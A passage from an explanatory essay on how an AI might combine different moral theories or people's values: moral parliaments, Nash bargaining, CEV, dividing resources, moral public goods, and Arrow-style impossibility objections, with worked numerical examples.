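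The two theories are mirror images, so any impartial way of putting them on a common scale has to treat them alike. If each theory's larger gap is worth 2 and its smaller gap 1, then C scores 2/3 × 1 and D scores 1/3 × 2, so averaging ranks them equally. For the disagreement point, Cotton-Barratt used each theory's expected value from a lottery over the theories' favourites, weighted by credence. Nash's solution then takes A for certain in the first decision and D three times out of four in the second. If Theory 1 also gets more bargaining power because it has more delegates, as he later thought it should, D's chance falls to two in three. Bargaining therefore differs from averaging, because Theory 2 gives up the decision where it has less at stake and gets more in return than any impartial average would give it.

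The most troubling comment concerned an AI that takes its values from a vote among several value systems and is designing a more powerful successor. A majority can vote for a successor that excludes the other value systems. The commenter had discussed the parliament at two workshops in Boston on MIRI's research problems, where participants found no voting rule that reliably prevents this. Yudkowsky's initial dynamic has the same problem, since its main purpose is to choose what replaces it.

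The thread ended without an agreed model. Five years later, richard_ngo (2019) reported in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* that he couldn't find any paper developing the idea in detail, and that Bostrom's blog post was still the most cited source.

### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord published such a paper in 2021. They call the lottery rule *proportional chances voting* and keep Bostrom's pretence: the delegates believe a lottery will decide, but the most popular option wins. Kira's parliament would have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. The other 60 delegates have a strong reason to bargain against the pork pie that the 40 don't share. The 10 for animal welfare also have a strong reason to bargain against the clams, and nobody strongly objects to lentils, so Newberry and Ord expect lentil curry to win. This method doesn't require comparing scores across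 theories, and no theory can gain seats by treating everything as enormously important.

They also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than expected choiceworthiness. Suppose your credence that only humans matter rises to 75%. If we take the scores in the legacy example at face value, the clinic has an expected score of 7.5 and the vaccine 7, so averaging favors the clinic. The parliament could still choose the vaccine. Without a deal, the human delegates expect a score of 7.5 and the animal delegates 2.5. If they agree to cast 30 votes for the clinic and 70 for the vaccine, their expected scores rise to 7.9 and 4.9, and the vaccine wins.

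But a deal with 60 votes for the clinic and 40 for the vaccine, worth 8.8 and 2.8 to the two sides, would also be better for both than no deal, and the clinic would then win. The voting rule is precise, but the result can depend on which deal the delegates reach. Newberry and Ord don't specify this, and they accept that their account isn't a full formal specification.

Newberry and Ord count the cycles as a major theoretical defect. The obvious fix is to put more decisions before the parliament at once, so that delegates can concede on those that matter little to them and insist on those that matter a lot. In the extreme case, the parliament would meet once and decide everything you will ever do, which removes the cycles but gives almost no practical guidance. They settle for convening the parliament when it seems appropriate. They also point out that some defect is hard to avoid. Nick Beckstead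 had shown that, under uncertainty about facts, a decision rule must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices.

### Nash bargaining among theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, do specify which deal the delegates reach. They use a version of Nash's solution in which theories with more credence have more bargaining power. For two theories, you choose the option, or the lottery over options, that maximises

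(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

Here *u* is the score under each theory, *d* is the score at the disagreement point, and each gain is raised to the power of your credence *p*. Splitting a theory into several identical versions doesn't change the result, because their exponents add up to the original exponent. As in Nash's own solution, the theories need no common scale.

With the scores in the legacy example, and each theory's worst available score as the disagreement point, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's solution is the compromise at any credence between 30% and 70%. That is a good result, but it is unclear why the worst score should be the starting point. When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what happens if talks fail. Moral theories don't really bargain, so there is no such fact, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that one has to pick a disagreement point that gives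 sensible answers. Different choices can lead to different results. At 75% credence that only humans matter, starting from the worst scores gives a lottery with an 83% chance of the vaccine. Starting from the lottery over favourites, as Cotton-Barratt had done in 2014, gives a 48% chance of the vaccine and a 52% chance of the clinic.

Even an option that nobody would choose can change the result. In another of their examples, Abdullah awards a grant and is torn between counting only humans and counting all sentient creatures:

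| | All creatures | Only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credence is evenly split. If only the first three projects apply, the worst scores are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease gives gains of 5 and 9 over these scores, with a product of 45, and no other project has a higher product. If the rat experiment applies too, the worst scores become −50 and 0. The product is then 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash, so the money goes to cash instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this switch by calculating the worst scores without any option that is worse than another on every theory.

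They found no such repair for another problem, which is that the answer depends on how one divides up decisions. Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving a million dollars to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, on which the choice of donation matters far more, and 50% in common-sense morality, on which not killing matters far more. If she treats these as two separate problems, under Nash's solution she flips a coin for each, which gives an average of 0 on both theories with the paper's scores. If she treats them as one problem, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. Nobody can treat their whole life as one decision, so Nash's solution would be usable only if it gave roughly the same answer when decisions were divided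 up.

Their last objection is that Nash's solution gives no reason to prefer hedging to a gamble. Many people who can't decide between a charity for the poor and one for animals want to split their money. Nash's solution can justify this, but it rates flipping a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one form of expected choiceworthiness, which puts theories on a common scale by equalising how widely their scores vary. They think the best remaining argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism somewhat better, though not completely.

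Philosophers are still working on this approach. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that you should divide your resources among projects in proportion to your credence in the theories that recommend them. They say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, but that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it. They build a new bargaining model that does.

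### From theories to people

A commenter in the 2014 thread described a parliament whose delegates are versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. This is a halfway step between delegates for theories and delegates for different people. It at least gives an AI a way to decide what to do if a person's extrapolated values depend on the order in which they hear the arguments.

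In his Arbital article on CEV, Yudkowsky applies Bostrom's model to humanity as a whole to explain why a small group with strong feelings need not lose to a large group with weak ones. Each person has a limited share of influence and can use much of it on one decision. Vegans therefore don't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because most people would gain little from harming animals and would readily trade away their votes on that issue. Some people may still want the programmers to build in protection for animals from the start, but Yudkowsky argues that it's fair to make them use some of their influence on it, as everyone else must for what they want.

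This gives CEV a way, missing from the 2004 essay, to register how strongly people feel without putting their utilities on a common scale. But the transfer also makes the pretended lottery work like the random-dictator fallback that Yudkowsky later rejected, giving the same power to a few fanatics who sincerely want a hell for everyone else. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, traces this power to the pretence, because all the delegates believe that even a handful of votes for the maximum punishment has some chance of success. The majority will therefore vote for a lesser punishment, which can still be horrifying, to make the fanatics drop their demand. Bostrom's ban on blackmail doesn't help, since the fanatics aren't bluffing.

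Cederborg doesn't think one can simply drop the pretence, because then any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. The pretence protects minorities, but it also gives hostile minorities their power. He proposes ignoring a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. This would stop the fanatics, but the AI would have to work out which preferences are about whom, which is hard when people share a world. If Ana wants the clinic on the plot where Ben wants a park, it isn't obvious whether her preference is partly about Ben.

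Other differences between theories and people matter even when nobody is a fanatic:

- *Honesty.* Newberry and Ord note that real delegates would eventually see through the pretended lottery. Since theirs are imaginary, they simply stipulate that the delegates don't know, and they say one could deal with delegates who misstate their preferences in the same way. An AI could also simulate honest delegates for real people. But it would still need to learn what those people want, and they can lie about it.
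- *Seats.* A theory's seats reflect how likely it is to be true. If Kira becomes certain that a theory is false, she can expel its delegates without wronging anyone. A person's seat isn't a probability, so one needs some other reason for the number of seats each person gets.
- *Losing.* When there is no compromise and 60 delegates outvote 40, you act on the theory you think more likely, which seems sensible. If the delegates stand for 100 people, the same result is plain majority rule, and the 40 could reasonably ask for a real lottery or for their turn. Bostrom replaced the lottery with a vote to avoid the cost of randomising. For people, the 40% chance that this takes away may be exactly what fairness requires.
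- *Consent.* Theories can't walk out. People can refuse to cooperate, or fight, and what happens then is a real disagreement point. The bargaining model fits people better than theories here, but it also rewards whoever would do best in a fight.

### Recent proposals for AI systems

In the "Moral Uncertainty" section of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks (2025) suggests that AI systems could simulate a moral parliament representing "important moral views or stakeholders". This description covers both Bostrom's version and Yudkowsky's, although a rule that is fair to stakeholders may serve no purpose when applied to moral views. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also favour a parliamentary approach to alignment and suggest ways to develop and test it.

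Some recent designs keep the bargaining but don't give moral theories seats. In one of the prompts in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), a language model has to choose between applying a simple moral rule, which takes little computation, and simulating what rational bargainers would agree to under idealised conditions, which takes more. If it simulates the bargainers, it must treat their agreement as the moral answer. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that first compares moral theories by rank, without seats or bargaining. Its users rank the theories by how strongly they believe them, and a higher-ranked theory always takes priority. In the paper's example, someone could steal insulin, which is best on a utilitarian theory, or wait, which is best on an absolutist one. If the utilitarian theory ranks higher, no absolutist objection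 to stealing can outweigh it, however serious. The planner needs another way to choose between the theories only when they have equal rank.

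## Dividing resources instead of merging values

CEV and the moral parliament both produce one decision for everybody. Another approach is to divide resources, so that Ana, Ben and Chandra each get a share to use as they like. Dividing a single plot of land doesn't help much, since a third of a clinic is little use to Ana, but a superintelligence might have whole galaxies to distribute. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered the most direct version of the idea, which was to build an AI that gives every individual their own wish and so avoid the risk of a majority tyrannising everyone else.

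### Individual wishes as a starting point

Yudkowsky thought that serving each person's volition separately might be a good eventual outcome but was a bad initial design. An AI that does this still needs rules about where one person's domain stops and how people in different domains can affect each other. No individual's volition could rewrite those rules, so the programmers would have to get them exactly right on the first try. A collective procedure such as CEV could instead decide to hand everything over to individuals. He called this a "one-way hatch" because people could go from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back.

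The rules would also have to define an individual, and infants show how hard that is. If an AI extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes from the infant's mind alone, it might find no wish to become a human adult, because that expectation comes from genes and parents. The AI might then help the child grow into some kind of super-infant instead. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise have no wish for what others would consider rescue. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know the right answer. A future civilisation might let infants go their own way, or it might require every mind to reach some minimum level of maturity before choosing its own path. He objected that starting with individual volition would settle the question before anyone had thought about it.

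A libertarian reader objected that the procedure could coerce people who only wanted to be left alone. Yudkowsky replied that imposing libertarianism on humankind is also a choice made for everyone. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to propose a starting procedure that allows coercion. He would have started with individuals if an individual procedure could later become a collective one, but not the reverse. He also guessed that whatever replaced CEV would have a bill of rights built in.

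The argument that a collective procedure leaves a way out is weaker than it looks. People with separate shares could also agree to pool them, although anyone could refuse, so a few holdouts could block improvements. And a collective procedure can remove the way out permanently, for instance if a selfish majority uses it to disenfranchise everyone else. It isn't obvious which starting point is more cautious.

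### Two proposals from 2010

In 2010, a LessWrong commenter suggested using an equal division of the universe as a benchmark. Each part would be optimised for one person's preferences, with trade between parts so that people could also influence what happens elsewhere. The commenter called this a lower bound, since it would be a great improvement on the present even if people's values had little in common. A good method of combining values should therefore do at least as well.

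Dividing resources provides a baseline for testing other proposals. A rule passes if each person gets at least as much as they would from their own share of the resources. A version of CEV in which the majority disenfranchises a minority would fail this test.

It is less clear what counts as an equal part, because parts of equal size can have very different values to different people. One person may want the Earth, while another may prefer an empty galaxy. The theory of fair division has more exact standards, and *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (2025) illustrates two of them with a cake for a million people. The first requires that each person value their slice at no less than a millionth of the whole cake's value. The second is more demanding and requires that each person find their slice at least as good as anybody else's.

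Another commenter doubted that division would benefit everyone, because an altruist might be worse off if selfish people greatly outnumbered altruists and could do what they liked in their own parts. Someone replied that only a person whose values consisted mostly of wanting to punish others could lose from the change, and that no human is like that. This reply addresses spite but leaves open the altruist's worry about what selfish people might do. Somebody else pointed out that people may one day merge into larger minds, which would make them hard to count. A defender of the idea suggested dividing the universe once and for all among the people alive now.

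A second proposal from 2010 divides the chance of control among people instead of dividing space. Each person gets an AI with that person's utility function, and on a set date a supervising system picks one of the AIs at random to take over the universe. Until then, the AIs negotiate, and the supervisor helps enforce their agreements. If they all agree on a plan, the supervisor's choice no longer matters, because any of the AIs would carry out the plan.

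For the plot of land, this gives each of the three buildings a one-in-three chance if talks fail. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier, that lottery is worth 0.6 to Ana, 0.5 to Ben and about 0.53 to Chandra. None of the three buildings is better than the lottery for all of them. Suppose an architect offers a few flats above a small clinic, with a garden, and each resident values this plan at 0.7. All three AIs would accept it, and they don't need a common unit of utility because each compares the plan with the lottery on its own scale. The proposal also fixes the disagreement point, because the lottery would really take place if talks failed, whereas Bostrom's delegates only believe in theirs.

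One critic thought that powerful people would never accept equal chances, because they had worked hard for their advantages. The proposer answered that the method would also work with unequal chances. Another problem was that an AI might threaten to do something terrible if it won, to extract concessions. The proposer suggested treating any outcome that is worse for someone than the lottery as exactly as good for them as the lottery, so that threatening anything worse would gain nothing. But this doesn't stop the fanatics in Cederborg's example, because the chance that they win is already part of the lottery.

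Some participants wanted to combine people's preferences directly and fairly, without making AIs bargain. One difficulty is that people also have preferences about how to combine preferences, so those would need to be combined first. Dividing resources or holding a lottery avoids this circularity because somebody picks a starting point, but that choice needs its own justification.

### Personal universes

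*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposed giving each person a whole simulated universe to avoid having to combine different people's values. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, divided the alignment problem into three parts: learning each person's values, combining them in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumed that someone would solve the first and left most of the third aside. Citing Arrow among others, he argued that the second was probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

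In his proposal, superintelligent AIs run a separate simulation for each person and keep adjusting it to that person's extrapolated volition. The simulations would be so detailed that people couldn't tell them from physical reality. Someone could enter their simulation as a software copy of themselves, or keep their biological body and let robots look after it. They could be a king, a slave or a villain, and the other characters could be "philosophical zombies", which behave like people but have no experiences. Two people could also share a simulation if they found values that suited both and could separate again.

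Yampolskiy claimed that nobody would have to compromise, even on small details, and that people could undo actions they regretted. He also claimed that if the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside that universe. He argued that the arrangement is better for everyone except those who want other people to get less of what they value.

He also admitted some limits:

- People with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other simulations, or the physical world that runs them.
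- A superintelligence would have to act as the operating system for physical reality and allocate resources among the universes.
- Living in a "fake" world might harm people psychologically. Yampolskiy suggested making them forget that it is simulated.
- The AI would need some measure of how satisfied each person is, and such measures are hard to design and easy to abuse.

The simulations still need an operating system, which brings back much of the problem that Yampolskiy wanted to avoid. Every simulation needs hardware and energy, so somebody has to decide who gets a universe and how large it can be. He suggested copying a person at different points in their life and giving each copy its own simulation. If copies count as people, anyone could claim more resources by copying themselves. If the AI that runs the hardware fails, it fails for everyone at once.

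### What happens in other people's shares

Yampolskiy's exception covers spiteful people, but it also covers anyone who wants to stop a neighbour from torturing conscious beings, because they too want the neighbour to get less of what the neighbour values. Many people's values are partly about what happens to others, wherever it happens. For example, a vegetarian who gets a galaxy free of slaughterhouses may still care about the slaughterhouses in the next one.

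Using philosophical zombies, which have no conscious experience, as characters would prevent cruelty, but some owners might want real victims. Under CEV, a selfish majority would first have to vote to allow real victims. With separate shares, owners could have them without a vote unless a common rule prohibited it. People would have to agree on that rule and on which animals and digital minds it protects.

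A LessWrong commenter raised a harder case for a related scheme that would give each user the experiences they want. Suppose one user wants an experience that includes a detailed simulation of you suffering. If that user controls the simulated copy, you may be horrified and unable to stop it. If the copy counts as a person who gets what it wants, the outcome is terrible by the user's own standards. Even separate universes would not let everyone have what they want.

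Trade could solve some of these conflicts. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a future in which most people care little about digital minds. If treating those minds well is cheap, the minority who do care could pay for it. But trade also makes extortion possible. In another example, Alice doesn't care about animals, and she threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. Whether or not he pays, Bob is worse off than he would be without Alice. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value, if bad things matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. They aren't sure that a legal system could reliably prevent this.

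### People who don't exist yet

Dividing the universe among everyone alive gives future people nothing of their own. In a later LessWrong discussion, one writer objected that this would make present people oligarchs over everyone born later and lock in present values. It would also give people a reason to have as many children who shared their ideals as possible before the division.

One commenter defended dividing resources equally among people alive now, arguing that people act to get what they value and that anyone who cares about future generations can provide for them from their own share. Someone else replied that if you didn't know whether you would be born early or late, you wouldn't agree to give everything to the early people. The first commenter saw no reason to decide as if you didn't know when you would be born.

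Like a division of resources among living people, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts with living people only. But a collective procedure could later give new people a say, whereas after a permanent division, people born later would depend on the owners' generosity.

### Trade between shares

The 2010 proposal to divide resources equally relied on trade to improve on the initial division, and in some cases the gains could be very large. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a comfortable, common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants to produce as much well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want, because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy.

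Dividing resources works less well when everybody's preferences are *linear* in resources, so that two galaxies are worth twice as much to them as one. If two such people each own a galaxy, trade can at most double what either has, because the best possible deal for either would have both galaxies run just as they like. Even that would require a "hybrid good", such as a society that is ideal both for someone who values bliss and for someone who values wisdom. Hybrid goods may be hardest to find between people whose values look similar. For example, two people who worship different gods can't worship both at once, so each might gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other.

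The timing of the bargain also matters. If people bargained today, some would settle for comforts that soon stop adding much to their lives. Once they are very rich and have those comforts, their remaining wants may be much harder to satisfy, because each additional unit of resources could matter as much to them as the last.

### Goods that everyone values

People with separate shares may also neglect things they all want. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, described a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. A noble who gives a peasant a dollar therefore gets only a hundredth of the value of keeping it. But if a tax makes all thousand nobles give a dollar, each loses one dollar and values the result at ten dollars,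 so every noble would vote for the tax even though none would donate alone.

Christiano called redistribution in this case a *moral public good*, something many people want for moral reasons but nobody finds worth funding individually. The economist Milton Friedman had already described the problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), as William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor note in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026).

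Their main example applies it to the division of the universe. A million people own a galaxy each. They can use it for something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or for something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone values the private use of a galaxy 1,000 times as much as the shared use, and doesn't care about other people's private uses. If *x* is the fraction of your own galaxy that you keep for private use, and *g* is the number of galaxies that everyone together devotes to the shared good, your utility is

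*u* = 1,000*x* + *g*

Each person gets 1,000 if everybody keeps their galaxy for private use, and 1,000,000 if everybody funds the shared good. Every owner gains a thousandfold by their own standards, so we can conclude that funding the shared good is better without comparing one person's utility with another's. With only 1,000 owners, the two arrangements would be equally good, and with fewer, private use would be better.

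But each owner would do even better by keeping their own galaxy while the others give theirs up. If you alone keep yours, you get 1,000 from it and 999,999 from the others, for a total of 1,000,999. Keeping your galaxy gains you 999 whatever the others do, so without a binding agreement, all the owners keep their galaxies and get 1,000 each. In this case, an equal division without trade gives everyone a thousandth of what they could have had.

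Forethought also compares three ways of dividing $100 trillion in a world of 10 billion people. In this model, people buy basic goods for themselves as well. Each person's utility is √*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*, where *x* is spending on their own basic goods, *y* is spending on their other private projects, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
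|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone never funds the shared good, because a dollar spent on it is worth far less to them than the 0.025 they get from a private project. If everyone contributes, the group gives $10 billion in total for each dollar one person gives. That total is worth 0.05 to that person, twice as much as the private project.

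Forethought was at first optimistic that advanced AI could help people make such deals voluntarily, by making contracts easy to arrange and promises reliable, but found this surprisingly difficult. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs gives each person a good reason to sign, but a single refusal voids it. If 90% is enough, people have a reason to refuse and hope that enough others sign. Suppose 1,000 people value the shared good at 1% of their private projects, and each can sign a contract to spend a dollar on it. Even when people sign with the probability that makes signing and refusing equally attractive, the deal goes through only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001% of their private projects, the chance of success is 0.001%, although every signatory would get $900 of value for a dollar if the deal succeeded.

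People with advanced technology might also change their own values to avoid contributing. If you stop caring about the shared good, nobody can offer you a deal you would accept, and the others may provide it without you. That is a good result by your original values, so everyone is tempted to do the same.

Forethought argues against giving individuals total control over their own resources, and favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people to fund shared goods. This brings back a collective decision, because the government has to choose what to fund and some owners will pay for things they don't want. Someone would also need enough power to collect taxes from every galaxy, and people who favour division may be trying to avoid giving anyone that much power.

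The essay also considers a way to cooperate without a government. Very similar decision-makers may exist elsewhere in the universe, and your choice would be evidence about theirs. If you fund the shared good, you can expect many of them to do the same, which removes the advantage of letting others pay. But this only motivates people who count such evidence as a reason to act.

All this assumes that people would give up private projects for a shared good if it became cheap enough. Forethought notes that people today tend to give a fixed fraction of their income to charity, and rarely give much more when they learn how much good their money could do. If future owners behave the same way, coordination won't change how much they spend on shared goods. They might also coordinate in smaller groups. Suppose a billion nationalists value a benefit to their nation at 1% of a private project, and all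 10 billion people value some other good at 0.01%. Pooling resources with other nationalists makes each nationalist's contribution worth 10 million times as much to them as spending it on a private project, compared with 1 million times for pooling with everyone, so they would fund the national benefit. Many people might also pool their resources for something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

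## Arrow's theorem as an objection to CEV, 2011 to 2013

Even people with separate shares need to make some decisions together. Arrow proved that no rule for making such decisions from people's rankings can meet all five of his conditions. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote on LessWrong as lukeprog, argued that neuroscience offers CEV a way around Arrow's theorem. Eighteen months later an anonymous author wrote a reply disputing this.

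### Preferences as firing rates

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (lukeprog, 2011), Muehlhauser imagines that an AI has finished extrapolating everyone. Their beliefs now agree, because they have become ideal reasoners. (He relies here on a theorem of Robert Aumann: two people who start from the same probabilities, update them correctly and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions can't disagree.) But their preferences still differ, and the AI has to combine them. Muehlhauser wanted the resulting goals to meet four conditions:

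- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's preferences dictate what the AI does.
- *Determinism*: given the same choices and the same utility function, the AI always decides the same way.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one action to another, so does the AI.
- *Independence*: if the group prefers A to B and a new option C turns up, the group still prefers A to B, whatever people think of C.

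He took Arrow's theorem to mean that the AI can meet these conditions only if people's preferences are *cardinal*, meaning that they measure how much better one option is than another. Some economists had avoided cardinal preferences because people's choices reveal no natural unit for them. Muehlhauser answered that brains do encode preferences cardinally, and that the natural unit is "action potentials per second", the rate at which neurons fire.

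Sen's result means that cardinal preferences get around Arrow's theorem only if their strengths can be compared between people, so the unit matters more here than the strengths themselves. Firing rates would allow that comparison only if one extra spike per second in Ana's brain counts for as much as one in Ben's.

Several commenters doubted the neuroscience. Kaj Sotala suspected that the claim was dangerously oversimplified and asked Muehlhauser to submit it for peer review. Scott Alexander couldn't find the passage supporting it in Muehlhauser's longer summary of the research. He also worried that firing rates measure something like wanting, while CEV should use something closer to approving. For example, a smoker's neurons may fire strongly for a cigarette even if the smoker would rather not want it.

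Neuroscientists still dispute whether choices depend on values computed in the brain. WashU Medicine describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two options one after the other. When researchers delivered a high current while a monkey was considering one option, the monkey became more likely to choose the other. The researchers concluded that choices depend on values computed in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons varies with subjective value, but consider the possibility that the brain contains no cardinal, common-currency value at all. Even if the monkey researchers are right, their result concerns choices within one brain and gives no reason to treat one animal's firing rate as comparable with another's.

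### The missing unit

Wei Dai's objection to Muehlhauser's post applies whatever neuroscientists find. He didn't think many people regarded Arrow's theorem as the main obstacle to combining preferences. Modern economists tend to work with vNM utilities, which contain more information than rankings but have no common unit across people. Even if each brain stores utilities in a particular unit, Wei Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to weigh people's interests by that unit. Someone whose neurons fired twice as fast would count double just because of their physiology.

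Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know how to solve this problem and that it went beyond a post about Arrow's theorem.

 

Mitchell Porter, another commenter, asked why anyone should expect a unique way to combine utilities. He compared that expectation to believing in one objective morality, only a step removed. He also suspected that a single person, extrapolated far enough, would turn out mostly self-interested. If so, the principle that everyone counts equally would not be found in human brains, and would have to come from a democratic culture or from the people who build the AI.

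A natural unit would also invite abuse. Eugine_Nier raised the problem of *utility monsters*, people whose utilities are so large that a sum of utilities gives them nearly everything. Another commenter, roystgnr, explained that a person could become one by using self-modification to multiply their own utilities by 100. In the town example, tripling Ana's numbers was enough to get her the clinic. Her behaviour would not reveal the change, and Ben and Chandra have the same reason to inflate their own numbers.

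Banning such changes in real life wouldn't be enough for CEV. In the later version on Arbital, the AI works out what people would want if, among other things, they were better at modifying themselves, so the rewriting could happen inside the extrapolation.

### Two kinds of continuity

The title of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) echoes Arrow's 1950 paper "A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare". Its anonymous author accepted that human preferences might be cardinal but denied that this avoids Arrow's impossibility result, citing a theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler.

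Kalai and Schmeidler (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, took up a conjecture of Paul Samuelson's that Arrow's result would still hold if people and society expressed their preferences as vNM utilities. The zero and unit of each person's utilities carry no meaning in this setting. Kalai and Schmeidler proved that a rule must then make somebody a dictator if it meets three conditions:

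- *Unanimity*: the rule respects preferences that everyone shares.
- *Cardinal independence*: how the group values any subset of the options depends only on how people value the options in that subset.
- *Continuity*: a small enough change in people's utilities makes only a small change in the group's.

They also proved that the impossibility disappears without the continuity condition.

The anonymous author concluded that CEV can escape the theorem only by modelling human preferences without a continuity axiom, which would rule out vNM utilities. This confuses two conditions that are both called continuity. The vNM axiom applies to one person's preferences and requires, for example, that some gamble between the clinic and housing be exactly as good to Ana as the park. Kalai and Schmeidler's condition applies to the rule that combines people's preferences. Everyone in their model has vNM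 utilities, even in the case where the impossibility disappears. An AI could therefore describe each person with vNM utilities and still avoid the theorem by using a discontinuous rule. Dropping the vNM axiom would instead leave the AI without the utilities it was going to combine. A commenter called Nisan correctly described Kalai and Schmeidler's condition as one on the aggregation scheme, but nobody in the thread pointed out the author's mistake.

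Continuity seems desirable for CEV because an AI that predicts people's wishes will make small errors. What continuity requires depends on which changes count as small, and Nisan and another commenter, Qiaochu_Yuan, thought that Kalai and Schmeidler had chosen the wrong definition. Chichilnisky (1983), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, explains that Kalai and Schmeidler rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as in the town example. Someone who rates three options 0.001, 0 and 0 ends up with 1, 0 and 0, and so does someone who starts with 0.000001, 0 and 0. Only a person who doesn't care at all gets three zeros, so nobody can be *nearly* indifferent under this definition.

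Chichilnisky proved that, with a finite number of options, no continuous rule on these rescaled preferences can both treat everyone alike and respect unanimity. Adding up the rescaled utilities does both, so it must jump somewhere. For example, suppose Ana rates three options 1, 0.5 and 0, and Ben rates them 0, 0.5 and 1. Every option totals 1, so the group is indifferent. If Ben's middle rating rises to 0.51, the middle option leads by 0.01, and rescaling the totals gives it 1 and the other two 0. The rescaled totals change a lot, but the AI has only gone from a tie to a slight preference, so the flaw seems tolerable.

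### What happens if one simply adds

Qiaochu_Yuan worked out that adding rescaled utilities also breaks the independence condition. Suppose Ana has two other neighbours, Bo and Cy, and the three rate options A, B and C from 0 to 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bo | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |

B wins by 2.8 to 2. Suppose C becomes impossible, and the AI rescales everyone's ratings over the two remaining options. Ana's and Bo's ratings become 1 for A and 0 for B, and Cy's become the reverse, so A wins by 2 to 1. The winner has changed even though C had no chance of winning and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

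C provided useful information, even though its influence looks like a defect. Ana and Bo barely mind whether they get A or B compared with getting C, whereas Cy finds A as bad as C. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that imposing independence on ethical judgments was an unfortunate idea, and gives an example with much higher stakes. Four of five kindergarten children prefer *x*, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to *y*, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only *y* would cure. Someone who knows only how the children rank *x* and *y* would choose *x* by four to one. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add options in which one of the other four children dies instead. Each of those four would find their own death far worse than losing a toy. This shows how little one toy matters by comparison,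 even if none of the added options could happen, but independence forbids using that information.

Peitler and Schlag separate two requirements that people often confuse. One is that preferences about unavailable options don't affect the group's ranking of the available ones. The other, *menu-independence*, is that removing an option doesn't change how the group ranks the rest. An AI that rescales over the available options violates menu-independence, as the example shows. If it rescales over every possible option instead, B beats A whether or not C is available. But then opinions about C can affect the result even when C is unavailable. If Ana and Bo came to think C was exactly as good as B, their ratings would become 1, 0 and 0, and A would win by 2 to 1.

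Muehlhauser's fourth condition, about a new option turning up, is closer to menu-independence than to Arrow's condition. If it is read this way, an AI could meet all four of his conditions without any knowledge of neurons. It could add utilities rescaled over every possible option, or it could use only rankings and apply Borda's points system to every possible option.

In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if everyone had a utility function and the AI just added them up, ignoring the scale, and why he should care. Nisan answered that Kalai and Schmeidler's model doesn't allow this because no scale in it is the right one. Someone has to choose how to set the scale, and any choice will violate continuity or independence, though Nisan added that Yudkowsky probably didn't care about either. The post's author first replied that human values are fragile and an imperfect procedure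 would shatter them, but later apologised for misreading how the theorem applied to Yudkowsky's suggestion.

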